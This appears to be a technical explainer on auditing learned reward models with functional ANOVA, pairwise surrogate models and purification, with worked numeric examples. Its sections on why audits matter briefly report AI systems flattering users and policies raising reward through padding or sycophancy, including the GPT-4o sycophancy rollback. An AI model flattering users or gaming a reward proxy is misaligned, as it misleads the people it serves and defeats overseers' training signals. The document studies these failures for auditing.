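# Functional ANOVA with pairwise terms as an audit of learned reward models

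## What is a reward model, and what would an audit by effects and interactions show?

A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers use the score to rank responses or to train a language model. It stands in for an aim that is hard to write down as a rule. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that designers often have only descriptive guidelines for what they want and must convert them into a statistical model. "Give a helpful and honest answer" is one such guideline.

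A reward model's score comes with no explanation. If one answer gets 3.1 and another 1.4, the gap may come from accuracy, length, politeness or some mixture. Functional ANOVA (functional analysis of variance) splits a function of many inputs into a constant, the contributions of single inputs, the contributions of pairs, and those of larger groups. An auditor who applied it to a reward model and stopped at pairs would get curves and two-way tables showing what affects the score. It is difficult to make sure that these describe the reward model and not artifacts of the method.

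### How comparisons become a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions, then train a reward model on human judgements of which of two responses is better. Finally, they adjust the language model, called the policy at this stage, so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model. Recipes now include other stages, such as reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

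Comparisons are the raw material because people often find them easier than giving marks, and make them more reliably, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small addition: a linear layer that reads the network's internal state at the last token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and outputs one number. To connect that number with the human choices, developers assume the Bradley–Terry model:

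$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, and $r$ is the score. The chance that a judge prefers the first response depends only on how far its score exceeds the other's. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives about 73%, two points 88%, and three points 95%.

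Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the loss, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. Any part of the score that depends only on the prompt also cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt.

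An annotator may also weigh correctness, safety, politeness and clarity at once. As Oprea and Bâra (2026) stress in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, the training data record only which response won, not why. The reward model can therefore learn to reward any feature that tends to accompany winning responses, even if annotators didn't choose them for it.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways developers use a reward model's scores. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) updates the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. In rejection sampling, developers rank a batch of responses by score and use the best as further training examples. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N candidates and the user sees the one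 with the highest score, with no change to the language model itself.

Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy. For most prompts, Malik and colleagues gave each model one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing would score 25%. The best model averaged 84.1 across six domains. Across 113 reward models, this average had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 selection. It predicted the results of PPO training much less well, because some high-scoring reward models had started from a different base model than the policy and barely improved it. This kind of accuracy helps with choosing a reward model, but two models can reach the same accuracy by responding to quite different properties of the text.

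### Why it matters what a score depends on

Length is the clearest example. Annotators tend to choose longer responses, so length can become a proxy for quality, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes it as one of several correlated cues. Agreement with the user is another example. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found public reward models that often score agreeing with a mistaken user higher than correcting them.

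*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such differences. For a question about the health benefits of exercise, a plain answer lists three benefits in one short sentence. A padded version makes the same points in several times as many words, and a sycophantic version begins by calling the question insightful. If either version scores higher than the plain answer, a policy in training can easily raise its reward without improving its answers.

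OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a late April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling it back within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have made the model sycophantic in combination. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

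Several small effects in the same direction could have added up to this without any interaction. Even so, a breakdown of the combined reward might have shown before the release that it rewarded agreement more than it had before. OpenAI had no deployment test that tracked sycophancy, and its general tests looked good.

### Features, main effects and interactions

An audit needs a set of features, which are measured properties of a prompt or response. Some features are simple counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and bold-type markers. Other features are yes-or-no flags, such as whether a response contains a list. A feature can also be a rating of clarity or truthfulness from another language model acting as a judge, or the activity of a unit inside the reward model.

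The main effect of a feature is the part of the score that depends on that feature alone. A pairwise interaction is the part that depends on two features jointly and that no sum of their main effects can express. Bulleted lists make a good illustration, since they may earn more in long answers than in short ones. Suppose a reward model gives these average scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Prose | Bulleted list | Gain from the list |
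|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Long answer | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

A list adds 0.2 to the score in one row and 1.0 in the other. If the score were a sum of one effect for length and one for lists, these gains would be equal. Their difference, 0.8, is the double difference, which is the effect of changing one feature when a second is present minus its effect when the second is absent. A double difference of zero would mean that the two features contribute independently.

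For a response with features $z_1, \dots, z_d$, the general pairwise form is

$$r(z) = \mu + \sum_{j} f_j(z_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(z_j, z_k)$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, each $f_j$ is a main effect and each $f_{jk}$ a pairwise interaction. Statisticians call a model of this form a GA2M, for generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or a GAMI model. Its appeal is that people can look at every part of it. A main effect is a curve and, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) notes, a heatmap can display each pair. The number of pairs grows quickly, though: 20 features make 190 of them, and 100 features make 4,950. Analysts therefore usually keep only the pairs that matter and, as *BAM* (2026) puts it in its account of the GA2M, set the others to zero. The form also leaves out anything that takes three features at once, for instance a bonus for lists in long answers that applies only when the prompt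 asks for instructions.

Detecting an interaction requires comparing models that use the same features and differ only in whether those features can interact. Oprea and Bâra instead compared models with different features. They added four features to a text-based reward model, separately and then together, and measured how well it separated chosen from rejected responses by ROC-AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Text alone scored 0.74. Adding length raised the score to 0.77, toxicity to 0.80, a refusal indicator to 0.76 and similarity to the prompt to 0.79, while adding all four raised it to 0.84. They conclude that the features have weak effects individually and that their interactions influence preference learning. But a model without interactions could produce the same pattern, because four useful features normally improve the score more than one does. The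 joint gain of 0.10 is also smaller than the sum of the separate gains, 0.16.

### A readable reward model and a readable copy

There are two ways to arrive at a formula of this kind, and they support different claims.

One approach is to build the reward model in readable form from the start. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models into 329 separately scored criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept the 89 that were useful in their experiments, had language models score responses on each, and used a weighted sum of the scores as the reward. This is a main-effects model in which every effect is linear. The fitted weights favoured sycophancy, but the researchers could correct them directly, and models trained on the corrected reward became much less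 sensitive to users' stated opinions. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) likewise builds its reward on named concepts such as helpfulness and correctness.

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) fitted an additive model that used curves instead of straight lines. It took the ratings of ten language-model judges and predicted preference scores that another language model had produced while playing 14 different personas. The additive model accounted for 57.5% of the variance, and a small neural network that could combine the ratings in any way accounted for 57.8%.

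In models like these the formula is the reward, so nobody needs to check whether the two match. The ratings that go into the formula are still opaque, however. Each comes from a language model, and the formula does not show why a judge called one answer clear and another vague.

The other way is to leave an existing reward model as it is and fit a surrogate, a simpler model that reproduces its outputs. The idea is older than language-model rewards. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) applied it to risk scores such as COMPAS, a proprietary criminal-justice tool. They trained a transparent "student" model to mimic the scores, then compared it with a second transparent model trained on real outcomes. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms* (2023) does much the same with pairwise terms included. For a reward model, an auditor would score a large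 set of responses, measure their features, and fit the pairwise form to the scores, not to human preferences. A surrogate that predicted human preferences better than the reward model does would be a poor audit, because it would have failed to reproduce the errors the auditor is looking for.

Leaving pairwise terms out of a surrogate distorts its main effects. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018) explains that when a surrogate has only main effects, they absorb the best additive approximation of each interaction, and the rest becomes error. With equal numbers of each kind of answer in the invented table, such a surrogate would show a list adding 0.6 points, which is wrong for both short and long answers.

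### What an audit needs

First, the terms have to be unique. An auditor can write the table of four scores with short prose as the starting point, at 1.0, then add 0.2 for a list, 1.0 for length, and another 0.8 when both are present. An auditor can also start from the overall average of 1.8, then add 0.3 for a list or subtract it for prose, add 0.7 for a long response or subtract it for a short one, and include an interaction of 0.2 that is positive for long lists and short prose and negative for the other two. Both versions give the same four scores, but the main effect of a list is 0.2 points in the first and 0.6 in the second, so two auditors could publish contradictory reports about the same model without either making a mistake. They need a shared rule that fixes what counts as a main effect, including which distribution of responses to average over.

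The terms must also reproduce the score. The standard measure is fidelity, the share of the variance of the reward model's scores that the surrogate reproduces on responses it has not seen:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (r_i - \hat r_i)^2}{\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward model's score for response $i$, $\hat r_i$ the surrogate's, and $\bar r$ the average score. At 0.9 the curves and heatmaps account for most of what the reward model does on that kind of text. At 0.4 they may still be informative, but more than half of the variation lies elsewhere, in features that nobody measured or in combinations of three or more.

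Finally, auditors must be able to test the terms by changing the text. A surrogate is fitted to responses as they occur, and their features often occur together. Long answers with lists may also be more thorough, so a fitted interaction between length and lists could be a reward for thoroughness. Bharadwaj and colleagues raise this problem for simple correlations, and they addressed it by rewriting responses so that mainly one feature changed, then comparing the scores. Testing an interaction takes four versions of the same answer, short and long, each with and without a list. The double difference is 0.8 under either way of writing the table, so the auditors can agree on a prediction even before they agree on main effects. If the rewritten answers give a double difference near zero, the reward model was responding to something else that tends to come with lists in long answers.

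## How does functional ANOVA split a function, and when is the split unique?

Functional ANOVA splits a table of scores into terms built from averages. A feature's main effect is how far the average score moves once that feature is known, and the interaction between two features is whatever knowing both adds beyond their main effects. Wassily Hoeffding worked this out in 1948 for features that vary independently, in which case the split is unique. Features of text are rarely independent. The construction can be extended to dependent features in several ways, and these can give different answers about whether a reward model has any interaction.

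The averages apply to a function of the features, but a reward model scores text, and two responses with the same length and the same number of lists can get different scores. An audit therefore splits $F(z) = \mathbb{E}[r \mid z]$, the average score $r$ over responses in the reference distribution with features $z$, and treats the variation around that average as error. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) also defines interactions on the average outcome at each combination of features.

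### Independent features

The terms come in order of size, each one taking what the smaller ones left over:

$$f_0 = \mathbb{E}[F], \qquad f_j(z_j) = \mathbb{E}[F \mid z_j] - f_0$$

$$f_{jk}(z_j, z_k) = \mathbb{E}[F \mid z_j, z_k] - f_j(z_j) - f_k(z_k) - f_0$$

Substituting the main effects into the last line gives $\mathbb{E}[F \mid z_j, z_k] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid z_j] - \mathbb{E}[F \mid z_k] + \mathbb{E}[F]$. This has the same shape as the double difference, except that a feature is averaged over where the double difference would remove it. Terms for three or more features follow the same alternating pattern. If $S$ is any set of features, then

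$$f_S(z_S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, \mathbb{E}[F \mid z_T]$$

where the sum runs over all subsets of $S$, including the empty one. With $d$ features there are $2^d$ terms, and together they reproduce $F$ exactly. Twenty features already give more than a million terms, so the decomposition is only useful to a reader if the small ones carry most of the score.

If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated. Averaging $f_{jk}$ over $z_k$ with $z_j$ fixed turns the two-feature mean into $\mathbb{E}[F \mid z_j]$ and $f_k$ into zero, which leaves $\mathbb{E}[F \mid z_j] - f_j - f_0 = 0$. In the same way, every term averages to zero over any one of its features while the others stay fixed. Of any two different terms, at least one contains a feature that the other lacks. Averaging their product over that feature gives zero, because the term without it is constant and the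 term with it averages to zero. This argument needs independence because the distribution of the feature being averaged over must not change with the values of the other features.

Since the terms are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the whole:

$$\operatorname{Var}(F) = \sum_{S \neq \emptyset} \operatorname{Var}(f_S), \qquad \text{Sobol index of } S = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(f_S)}{\operatorname{Var}(F)}$$

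A term's Sobol index is its share of the variance, and these shares sum to 1. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) describes two indices for a single feature. The main-effect index counts only the feature's main effect, and the total index counts every term that includes the feature. A feature matters if its main-effect index is large, and it can be ignored if its total index is small.

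### A table worked in full

Suppose a reward model gives these average rewards to four kinds of answer, all equally likely (the numbers are again invented):

| | Plain | Bulleted | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Long | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Column average | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The constant is 1.5. Long answers average 2.5, so the main effect of length is +1 for long answers and −1 for short ones. Bullets have the same main effect, +1 with them and −1 without. A sum of these would give the long bulleted answer 3.5. It actually gets 4, so the interaction there is +0.5. The other entries follow by the same subtraction:

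| Answer | Reward | Constant | Length | Bullets | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, plain | 0 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Long, plain | 1 | 1.5 | +1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Short, bulleted | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Long, bulleted | 4 | 1.5 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 |

The average squares of the last three columns are 1, 1 and 0.25, which add up to 2.25, the variance of the four rewards. Length and bullets therefore have Sobol indices of 44% each, and the interaction has 11%. The total index of length is 56%. A surrogate without interactions could reproduce at most 89% of the variance on these answers.

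A regression with 0/1 coding, which takes the short plain answer as its starting point, gives a different impression. Let $L$ be 1 for a long answer and $B$ be 1 for a bulleted one. The same table is then

$$r = 0 + 1 \cdot L + 1 \cdot B + 2 \cdot LB$$

and the interaction coefficient is twice as large as either of the others. The coefficient of $L$ is the gain from length for plain answers only, which is 1, whereas the average gain from length is 2. The coefficient of $LB$ is the double difference, $4 - 1 - 1 + 0 = 2$. Because the product $LB$ is nonzero only for answers that are both long and bulleted, it overlaps heavily with $L$ and $B$, and most of its variation could be written as main effects.

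Coding the features as −1 and +1 removes the overlap. With $a$ for length and $b$ for bullets, the table becomes $r = 1.5 + a + b + 0.5\,ab$, which has the terms worked out above. Lengerich and colleagues point out that this "effect coding" coincides with functional ANOVA when all combinations have equal weight. An auditor who read the 0/1 coefficients as importances would report that the reward model depends mostly on the combination of length and bullets, even though the combination accounts for the smallest share of variance of the three terms.

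### What goes wrong when features are correlated

Owen and Prieur have a small example that shows the trouble. Put in terms of rewards, let $t$ be an answer's thoroughness and $l$ its length, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, following a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation 0.5. Let the score be $r = t + l$, which contains no interaction. The conditional-mean formulas nevertheless give

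$$f_t = 1.5\,t, \qquad f_l = 1.5\,l, \qquad f_{tl} = -0.5\,t - 0.5\,l$$

A thorough answer is probably also long, so the expected score rises by 1.5 for each unit of thoroughness. Each main effect includes half of the other feature's effect, and the "interaction" only cancels this double counting. The average squares of the three terms are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which sum to 5.25, more than the score's variance of 3.

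In 2007 the statistician Giles Hooker proposed a weighted decomposition that controls for dependence between the features. It chooses all terms together, by least squares, with each combination of features weighted by its density $w(z)$ in the reference distribution:

$$\min_{\{g_S\}} \int \Big( \sum_S g_S(z_S) - F(z) \Big)^2 w(z)\, dz$$

The terms must also satisfy a constraint, which Lengerich and colleagues write out in this form:

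$$\int f_S(z_S)\, w(z)\, dz_i\, dz_{-S} = 0 \quad \text{for every feature } i \text{ in } S$$

Here $z_{-S}$ stands for all the features outside the term. For a pair, the constraint means that $\mathbb{E}[f_{jk} \mid z_j] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[f_{jk} \mid z_k] = 0$. The interaction between length and bullets must average to zero over all responses of any given length, weighted by how often they occur. It must also average to zero over all bulleted responses and over all plain ones. In the example with thoroughness and length, the constraint gives $f_t = t$, $f_l = l$ and no interaction, as it should.

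Mathematicians call the resulting property hierarchical orthogonality. An interaction is uncorrelated with any function of just one of its two features, including their main effects. Two main effects can still be correlated with each other, and so can two interactions that share only one feature. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that all the terms are mutually uncorrelated only if the features are independent.

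This is why the variances of the terms no longer add up to the total variance. For $r = t + l$, the total variance is 3. Each main effect has variance 1, and the remaining 1 is twice their covariance, which belongs to neither feature alone. Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, assign each term its own variance plus its covariances with the other terms. Divided by the total variance, these indices sum to 1, and here each feature gets 50%.

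These shares can also be negative. If the score were $r = t - 0.3\,l$, a reward for thoroughness with a small penalty for length, length would get −8% and thoroughness 108%. Owen and Prieur object that a feature with no influence, at 0%, would then rank above one that the score depends on. They prefer the Shapley value from game theory, which adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one increases the explained variance. With independent features, this splits every interaction equally between its members, so length and bullets would get 50% each in the reward table. In the penalty example, length gets 7%.

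The Shapley value is never negative, but it can give credit to a feature that the reward model ignores. If the score depended only on thoroughness, $r = t$, length would still get 12.5% because it helps to predict thoroughness. That figure is sensible for predicting the score from incomplete information, but it would mislead an auditor asking whether the reward model responds to length. Hooker's terms give length a main effect of zero here, so curves and heatmaps, with their covariances reported separately, would be more useful to an auditor than a single importance figure per feature.

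### When a unique answer exists

Hooker's constraints don't always determine a unique set of terms. Chastaing and colleagues proved that they do if, for every split of the features into two groups, the joint density is everywhere at least some fixed positive fraction of the product of the two groups' densities. Owen and Prieur consider this condition too strict for many uses. It fails if some values are each common but never occur together. It even fails for correlated Gaussian features, because some combinations of values become too rare far out in the tails.

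Il Idrissi and colleagues replaced it with two milder conditions. No group of features may fully determine another, and the remaining dependence between groups must not be so strong that their effects become indistinguishable. Two Gaussian features satisfy both conditions unless they are perfectly correlated.

Text features can break even the milder conditions. The number of list items in a response determines whether it contains a list, so an audit that included both could shift part of the estimated effect from one to the other without changing any prediction. Word count and character count are so closely related that estimates of their separate effects would be unstable, even though neither exactly determines the other.

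### Exact solutions for dependent features

Until recently these results established that the terms exist without supplying a general formula for them. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, found one for features with a finite number of values. Its main idea is visible with two yes/no features. Let $p$ be the probability of each of the four combinations, and let $D$ be the double difference. The interaction is then

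$$f_{jk} = \pm \frac{D}{p \cdot \sum 1/p}$$

where the sum runs over the four combinations. The sign is plus when both features are present or both absent, and minus otherwise. Dividing by the probability is what makes it work: when the entries in a row are multiplied by their probabilities and added, they cancel, just as Hooker's condition requires. Main effects have a double difference of zero, so all of $D$ must come from the interaction, and this fixes the size. In the reward table each probability is 1/4, so every $1/p$ is 4, the sum is 16, and the interaction is $2 \times 4/16 = 0.5$.

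The general version builds one such inverse-probability function for each combination of feature values. It then finds the coefficients by solving a system of linear equations, which accounts for the overlap between the functions when features depend on each other. Solving the system exactly is practical for up to about 10,000 combinations, or 13 yes/no features.

A decomposition of this form exists however the features depend on each other, but it is unique only if every combination of feature values has positive probability. Suppose short bulleted answers never occur. The other three rewards in the table are 0, 1 and 4. These fit if length adds 1 and bullets add 3 with no interaction, but they fit equally well if bullets add 3 only in long answers, and no amount of data from this distribution would let us tell which is right.

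For such cases, Ferrere and colleagues use a procedure that starts with the lowest-order terms and skips any term that earlier ones already express. It would choose the description without an interaction, which predicts a score of 3 for a short bulleted answer. The actual score in the full table is 1. Ferrere and colleagues acknowledge that the ambiguity comes from the data and affects any additive decomposition of sparse categorical features. An auditor who finds no interaction should therefore check that all the relevant combinations occurred in the data.

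In their experiments, main effects alone reproduced a classifier's output almost perfectly on a data set of 8,124 mushrooms with 22 features. On poker hands, main effects had an $R^2$ of only 0.003, because the value of a hand depends on how its cards combine. For a network that recognised handwritten digits, main effects reached 0.54, and a larger model with 10,000 basis functions reached 0.86.

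*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) uses the same device for continuous features such as length, with polynomials divided by the density of the features involved. It proves that every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion of this kind, and that small changes in the function change the coefficients only slightly. The proof allows any form of dependence as long as the features lie within a bounded box and the joint density stays between two positive limits throughout it. This condition still fails when some combinations of feature values are missing. For example, a 20-word answer with 15 list items has practically zero density, even though both values are ordinary on their own.

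On six tabular data sets, main effects and pairwise terms reproduced more than 80% of the variance of every model tested, including neural networks and tree ensembles. None of these models scored text. The estimator also has to learn the densities from data, and its accuracy was left as an open question.

### Baseline, marginal and conditional versions

Many explanation tools don't use Hooker's constraints. They compute averages and subtract the lower-order terms, as in the independent case. They differ in how they handle the features outside a term. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik et al., 2025) distinguishes three versions. The baseline version sets the other features to fixed reference values. The marginal version draws them from their overall distribution, regardless of the studied features' values. The conditional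 version draws them only from cases that share those values.

With independent features the marginal and conditional versions agree. With correlated ones they can differ sharply. Take the score $r = t$ again, which depends on thoroughness alone, with a correlation of 0.5 between thoroughness and length:

| Version | Main effect of thoroughness | Main effect of length | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
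| Baseline (an average answer) | $t$ | 0 | 0 |
| Marginal | $t$ | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | $t$ | $0.5\,l$ | $-0.5\,l$ |
| Hooker | $t$ | 0 | 0 |

The conditional version correctly describes longer answers as scoring well, since they tend to be more thorough. This helps predict what best-of-N selection will favour among the responses a language model already writes. But its interaction comes entirely from the correlation between length and thoroughness. An auditor who wants to know how the score would change if length changed and thoroughness didn't needs the marginal version or Hooker's.

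The baseline version measures only departures from one particular answer. In the reward table, a short plain baseline gives main effects of 1 for length and 1 for bullets, and an interaction of 2, which are the 0/1 coefficients. With a long bulleted answer as the baseline, shortening it lowers the reward by 3, and so does removing the bullets. Doing both lowers it by 4 rather than 6, so the interaction is still 2. The main effects grow from 1 to 3 in size, so anyone who reports baseline effects should name the baseline.

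The marginal version has a different weakness. When features are correlated, it evaluates the model at unrealistic combinations of them, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) explains. A flexible model may behave erratically there because it saw few or no such examples in training. Hooker had the same concern about the usual diagnostics, which can give too much weight to regions of very low probability. Reward models also pose a practical problem, because somebody has to write a 20-word answer with 15 list items before the model can score it. If a surrogate model estimates the score instead, the result depends on how the surrogate extrapolates.

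Accumulated local effects, a method that Herbinger and colleagues compare with marginal averages, avoids most of this. It divides a feature's range into narrow intervals, moves each case only to the edges of its own interval, averages the resulting changes in output within each interval, and adds up those averages along the range. In the example, it would find no effect of length and would never pair an extreme length with an unsuitable answer.

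None of these versions can correct for an unmeasured feature. If the data left out thoroughness, all of them would give length a main effect of $0.5\,l$.

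## How does purification settle which effects are reported?

Purification moves any part of an interaction that a main effect can express into that main effect. The model's predictions don't change, but what a plot appears to show can reverse. Auditors need purification because many methods for fitting pairwise models don't fully enforce Hooker's conditions. The terms these methods produce are therefore one of many sets that add up to the same scores.

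### Four descriptions of one score

Suppose a reward model scores a response 0.25 if it has exactly one of two features, a list or a summary, and −0.25 if it has both or neither. Lengerich and colleagues show four ways to write such a function. In three of them, the interaction term follows a logical operation: AND (both features are present), OR (at least one is) or XOR (exactly one is).

| Version | Constant | Main effect of each feature, if present / absent | Interaction |
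|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.25 | +0.25 / −0.25 | −1 if both are present |
| OR | −0.75 | −0.25 / +0.25 | +1 if at least one is present |
| XOR | −0.25 | 0 / 0 | +0.5 if exactly one is present |
| Pure | 0 | 0 / 0 | +0.25 if exactly one is present, −0.25 otherwise |

An auditor using the AND version would report that the reward model favours lists and summaries but penalises using both. The OR version suggests instead that it penalises each of them but gives a bonus to any response with at least one. Yet all four versions give the same score to any given response. Lengerich and colleagues point out that a general preference for main effects over interactions would rule out the last two versions, which have no main effects, but wouldn't decide between the first two.

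Continuous features have the same problem. For example, the score $r = t + l + tl$ depends on thoroughness $t$ and length $l$, which are independent and each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each of the three terms accounts for a third of the variance. But the score also equals $(t+1)(l+1) - 1$, which has no separate term for either feature. Someone who read that product as the interaction would attribute all of the variance to the interaction.

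Lengerich and colleagues define a pure interaction as variance in the outcome that no smaller set of features can describe. For a pair, this means the term must meet Hooker's condition of averaging to zero at every value of either feature. The product $tl$ meets this condition, unlike $(t+1)(l+1)$. If all four combinations are equally common, only the last version in the table meets it. With equal weights, AND and OR are both XOR plus main effects, and their pure interactions have the same size and opposite signs.

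Purification can also change the conclusions of experiments. In 2016, Wright, Ziegler and König tested whether random forests, which average many decision trees, can learn interactions. They simulated genetic data from five formulas, and the results looked discouraging. Lengerich and colleagues purified the formulas and found that the interaction was equally strong in all four that had one, but the main effects were three times as strong in the "synergistic" formula as in the one meant to contain only an interaction. They concluded that random forests find an interaction more easily when its features also have strong main effects. Anyone who adds an interaction to an artificial reward to test an audit method should purify the formula first, because the test may otherwise accidentally compare main effects.

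### The mass-moving algorithm

Lengerich and colleagues call their algorithm mass-moving. It works on functions that are constant within bins, such as ensembles of decision trees. A main effect is then a list of numbers and a pairwise interaction is a table $T$. Each cell of the table has a weight $w_{ik}$, its share of the reference distribution. For one pair of features, the steps are:

1. Compute the weighted mean of each row, $m_i = \sum_k w_{ik} T_{ik} \big/ \sum_k w_{ik}$.
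2. Subtract $m_i$ from every cell in row $i$, and add it to the row feature's main effect at that value.
3. Do the same for the columns, adding their means to the column feature's main effect.
4. Repeat until every row and column has a mean of zero, or close to it.
5. Subtract the weighted mean of each main effect and add it to the constant.

Predictions stay the same because a response in row $i$ loses $m_i$ from one term and gains it in another. The paper's formula for the mean does not divide by the row's total weight, although the proof does. Without this division, step 2 does not bring the row's mean to zero.

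If the model has interactions of more than two features, the algorithm starts with the highest-order ones. It moves the means of a three-way term into the pairwise tables, then moves the means of those tables into the main effects. If it worked in the opposite order, it would later add means from the three-way term to pairwise tables it had already purified, and those tables might no longer be pure.

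A tree ensemble must be sorted into terms before it can be purified. Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) describe how to do this in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning*. A leaf's value depends only on the features in the splits that lead to it, so a leaf with one such feature goes into a main effect and a leaf with two goes into a pairwise table. Trees of depth two therefore give exactly the GA2M form. Terms with more features quickly become impractical because the number of cells multiplies with each feature. With 20 bins per feature, a four-way term has 160,000 cells. Yang and colleagues found purification difficult and sometimes impossible for terms with four or more features.

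Step 4 is needed because removing the column means can move the row means away from zero. Lengerich and colleagues prove that one pass is enough when the weights are equal along the rows or columns. One pass is also enough when the two features are independent, because the column means then average to zero within every row and subtracting them leaves the row means at zero.

For other weights, the paper states that each pass at least halves the mass still to be moved, so the algorithm would get from $M^0$ to below a tolerance $\epsilon$ after $\log_2(M^0/\epsilon)$ passes. This is too optimistic for strongly correlated features. In a two-by-two table where each feature is present half the time and the features have correlation $\rho$, each pass after the first leaves a fraction $\rho^2$ of the mass. This fraction is 36% at a correlation of 0.6 and 81% at 0.9. At 0.9, removing 99% of the mass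 takes 22 passes rather than the 7 that halving would imply. In the paper's simulations, almost all the mass moved in the first pass, but those simulations used equal or randomly drawn weights, which rarely produce such strong correlations.

Reordering a feature's categories doesn't change the purified terms. Purifying several models and then averaging them gives the same terms as averaging first, as long as the weights are the same, so an auditor who fits ten surrogates to different samples can do either. The *purify* function in InterpretML, an open-source Python package, takes a table and its weights and returns the pure interaction, the amounts it moved and the constant. It can process rows and columns in random order, which avoids a bias from always starting with the same feature.

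### The reward table when length and bullets go together

The table of rewards for length and bullets gave a short plain answer 0, a long plain or short bulleted one 1, and a long bulleted one 4. In 0/1 coding, each feature adds 1 and the interaction is 2 for long bulleted answers and 0 for all others. Suppose now that long answers usually have bullets and short ones usually don't. Short plain and long bulleted answers each have a weight of 0.4, and the other two kinds have 0.1 each. With the two lengths as rows, mass-moving changes the interaction like this:

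| Stage | Short, plain | Short, bulleted | Long, plain | Long, bulleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Row means (0 and 1.6) removed | 0 | 0 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| Column means (−0.32 and 0.32) removed | 0.32 | −0.32 | −1.28 | 0.08 |
| After the second pass | 0.24 | −0.63 | −0.97 | 0.16 |
| Limit | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.2 |

The closed formula from Ferrere and colleagues gives the same limit without any passes. The double difference is 2 and the inverse weights sum to 25, so the entries are $2/(0.4 \times 25) = 0.2$ and $-2/(0.1 \times 25) = -0.8$. The interaction's variance is 0.16 out of a total of 3.36, or 4.8%. It was 11% with equal weights, though the reward for each kind of answer is the same under both weightings.

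Other weights give other shares:

| Weight of short plain and long bulleted / of the other two | Correlation | Interaction in those cells | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.4 each | −0.6 | +0.8 / −0.2 | 16.7% |
| 0.25 / 0.25 each | 0 | +0.5 / −0.5 | 11.1% |
| 0.4 / 0.1 each | 0.6 | +0.2 / −0.8 | 4.8% |
| 0.475 / 0.025 each | 0.9 | +0.05 / −0.95 | 1.2% |

The double difference is 2 in every row. The share falls because main effects can fit the two common kinds of answer almost perfectly, and their mistakes on the rare kinds get little weight. An auditor who reported only the last figure could dismiss the interaction as negligible, although adding bullets raises the reward by 1 in a short answer and by 3 in a long one. The report should therefore include the double difference next to the variance share. Because the share depends on the weights, auditors who compare two reward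 models should purify both with the same weights.

The main effects stay at +1 and −1 in all four rows only because half of the answers are long and half have bullets. If the features were independent, the average gain from length would be 2.8 with bullets in 90% of answers and 1.2 with bullets in 10%.

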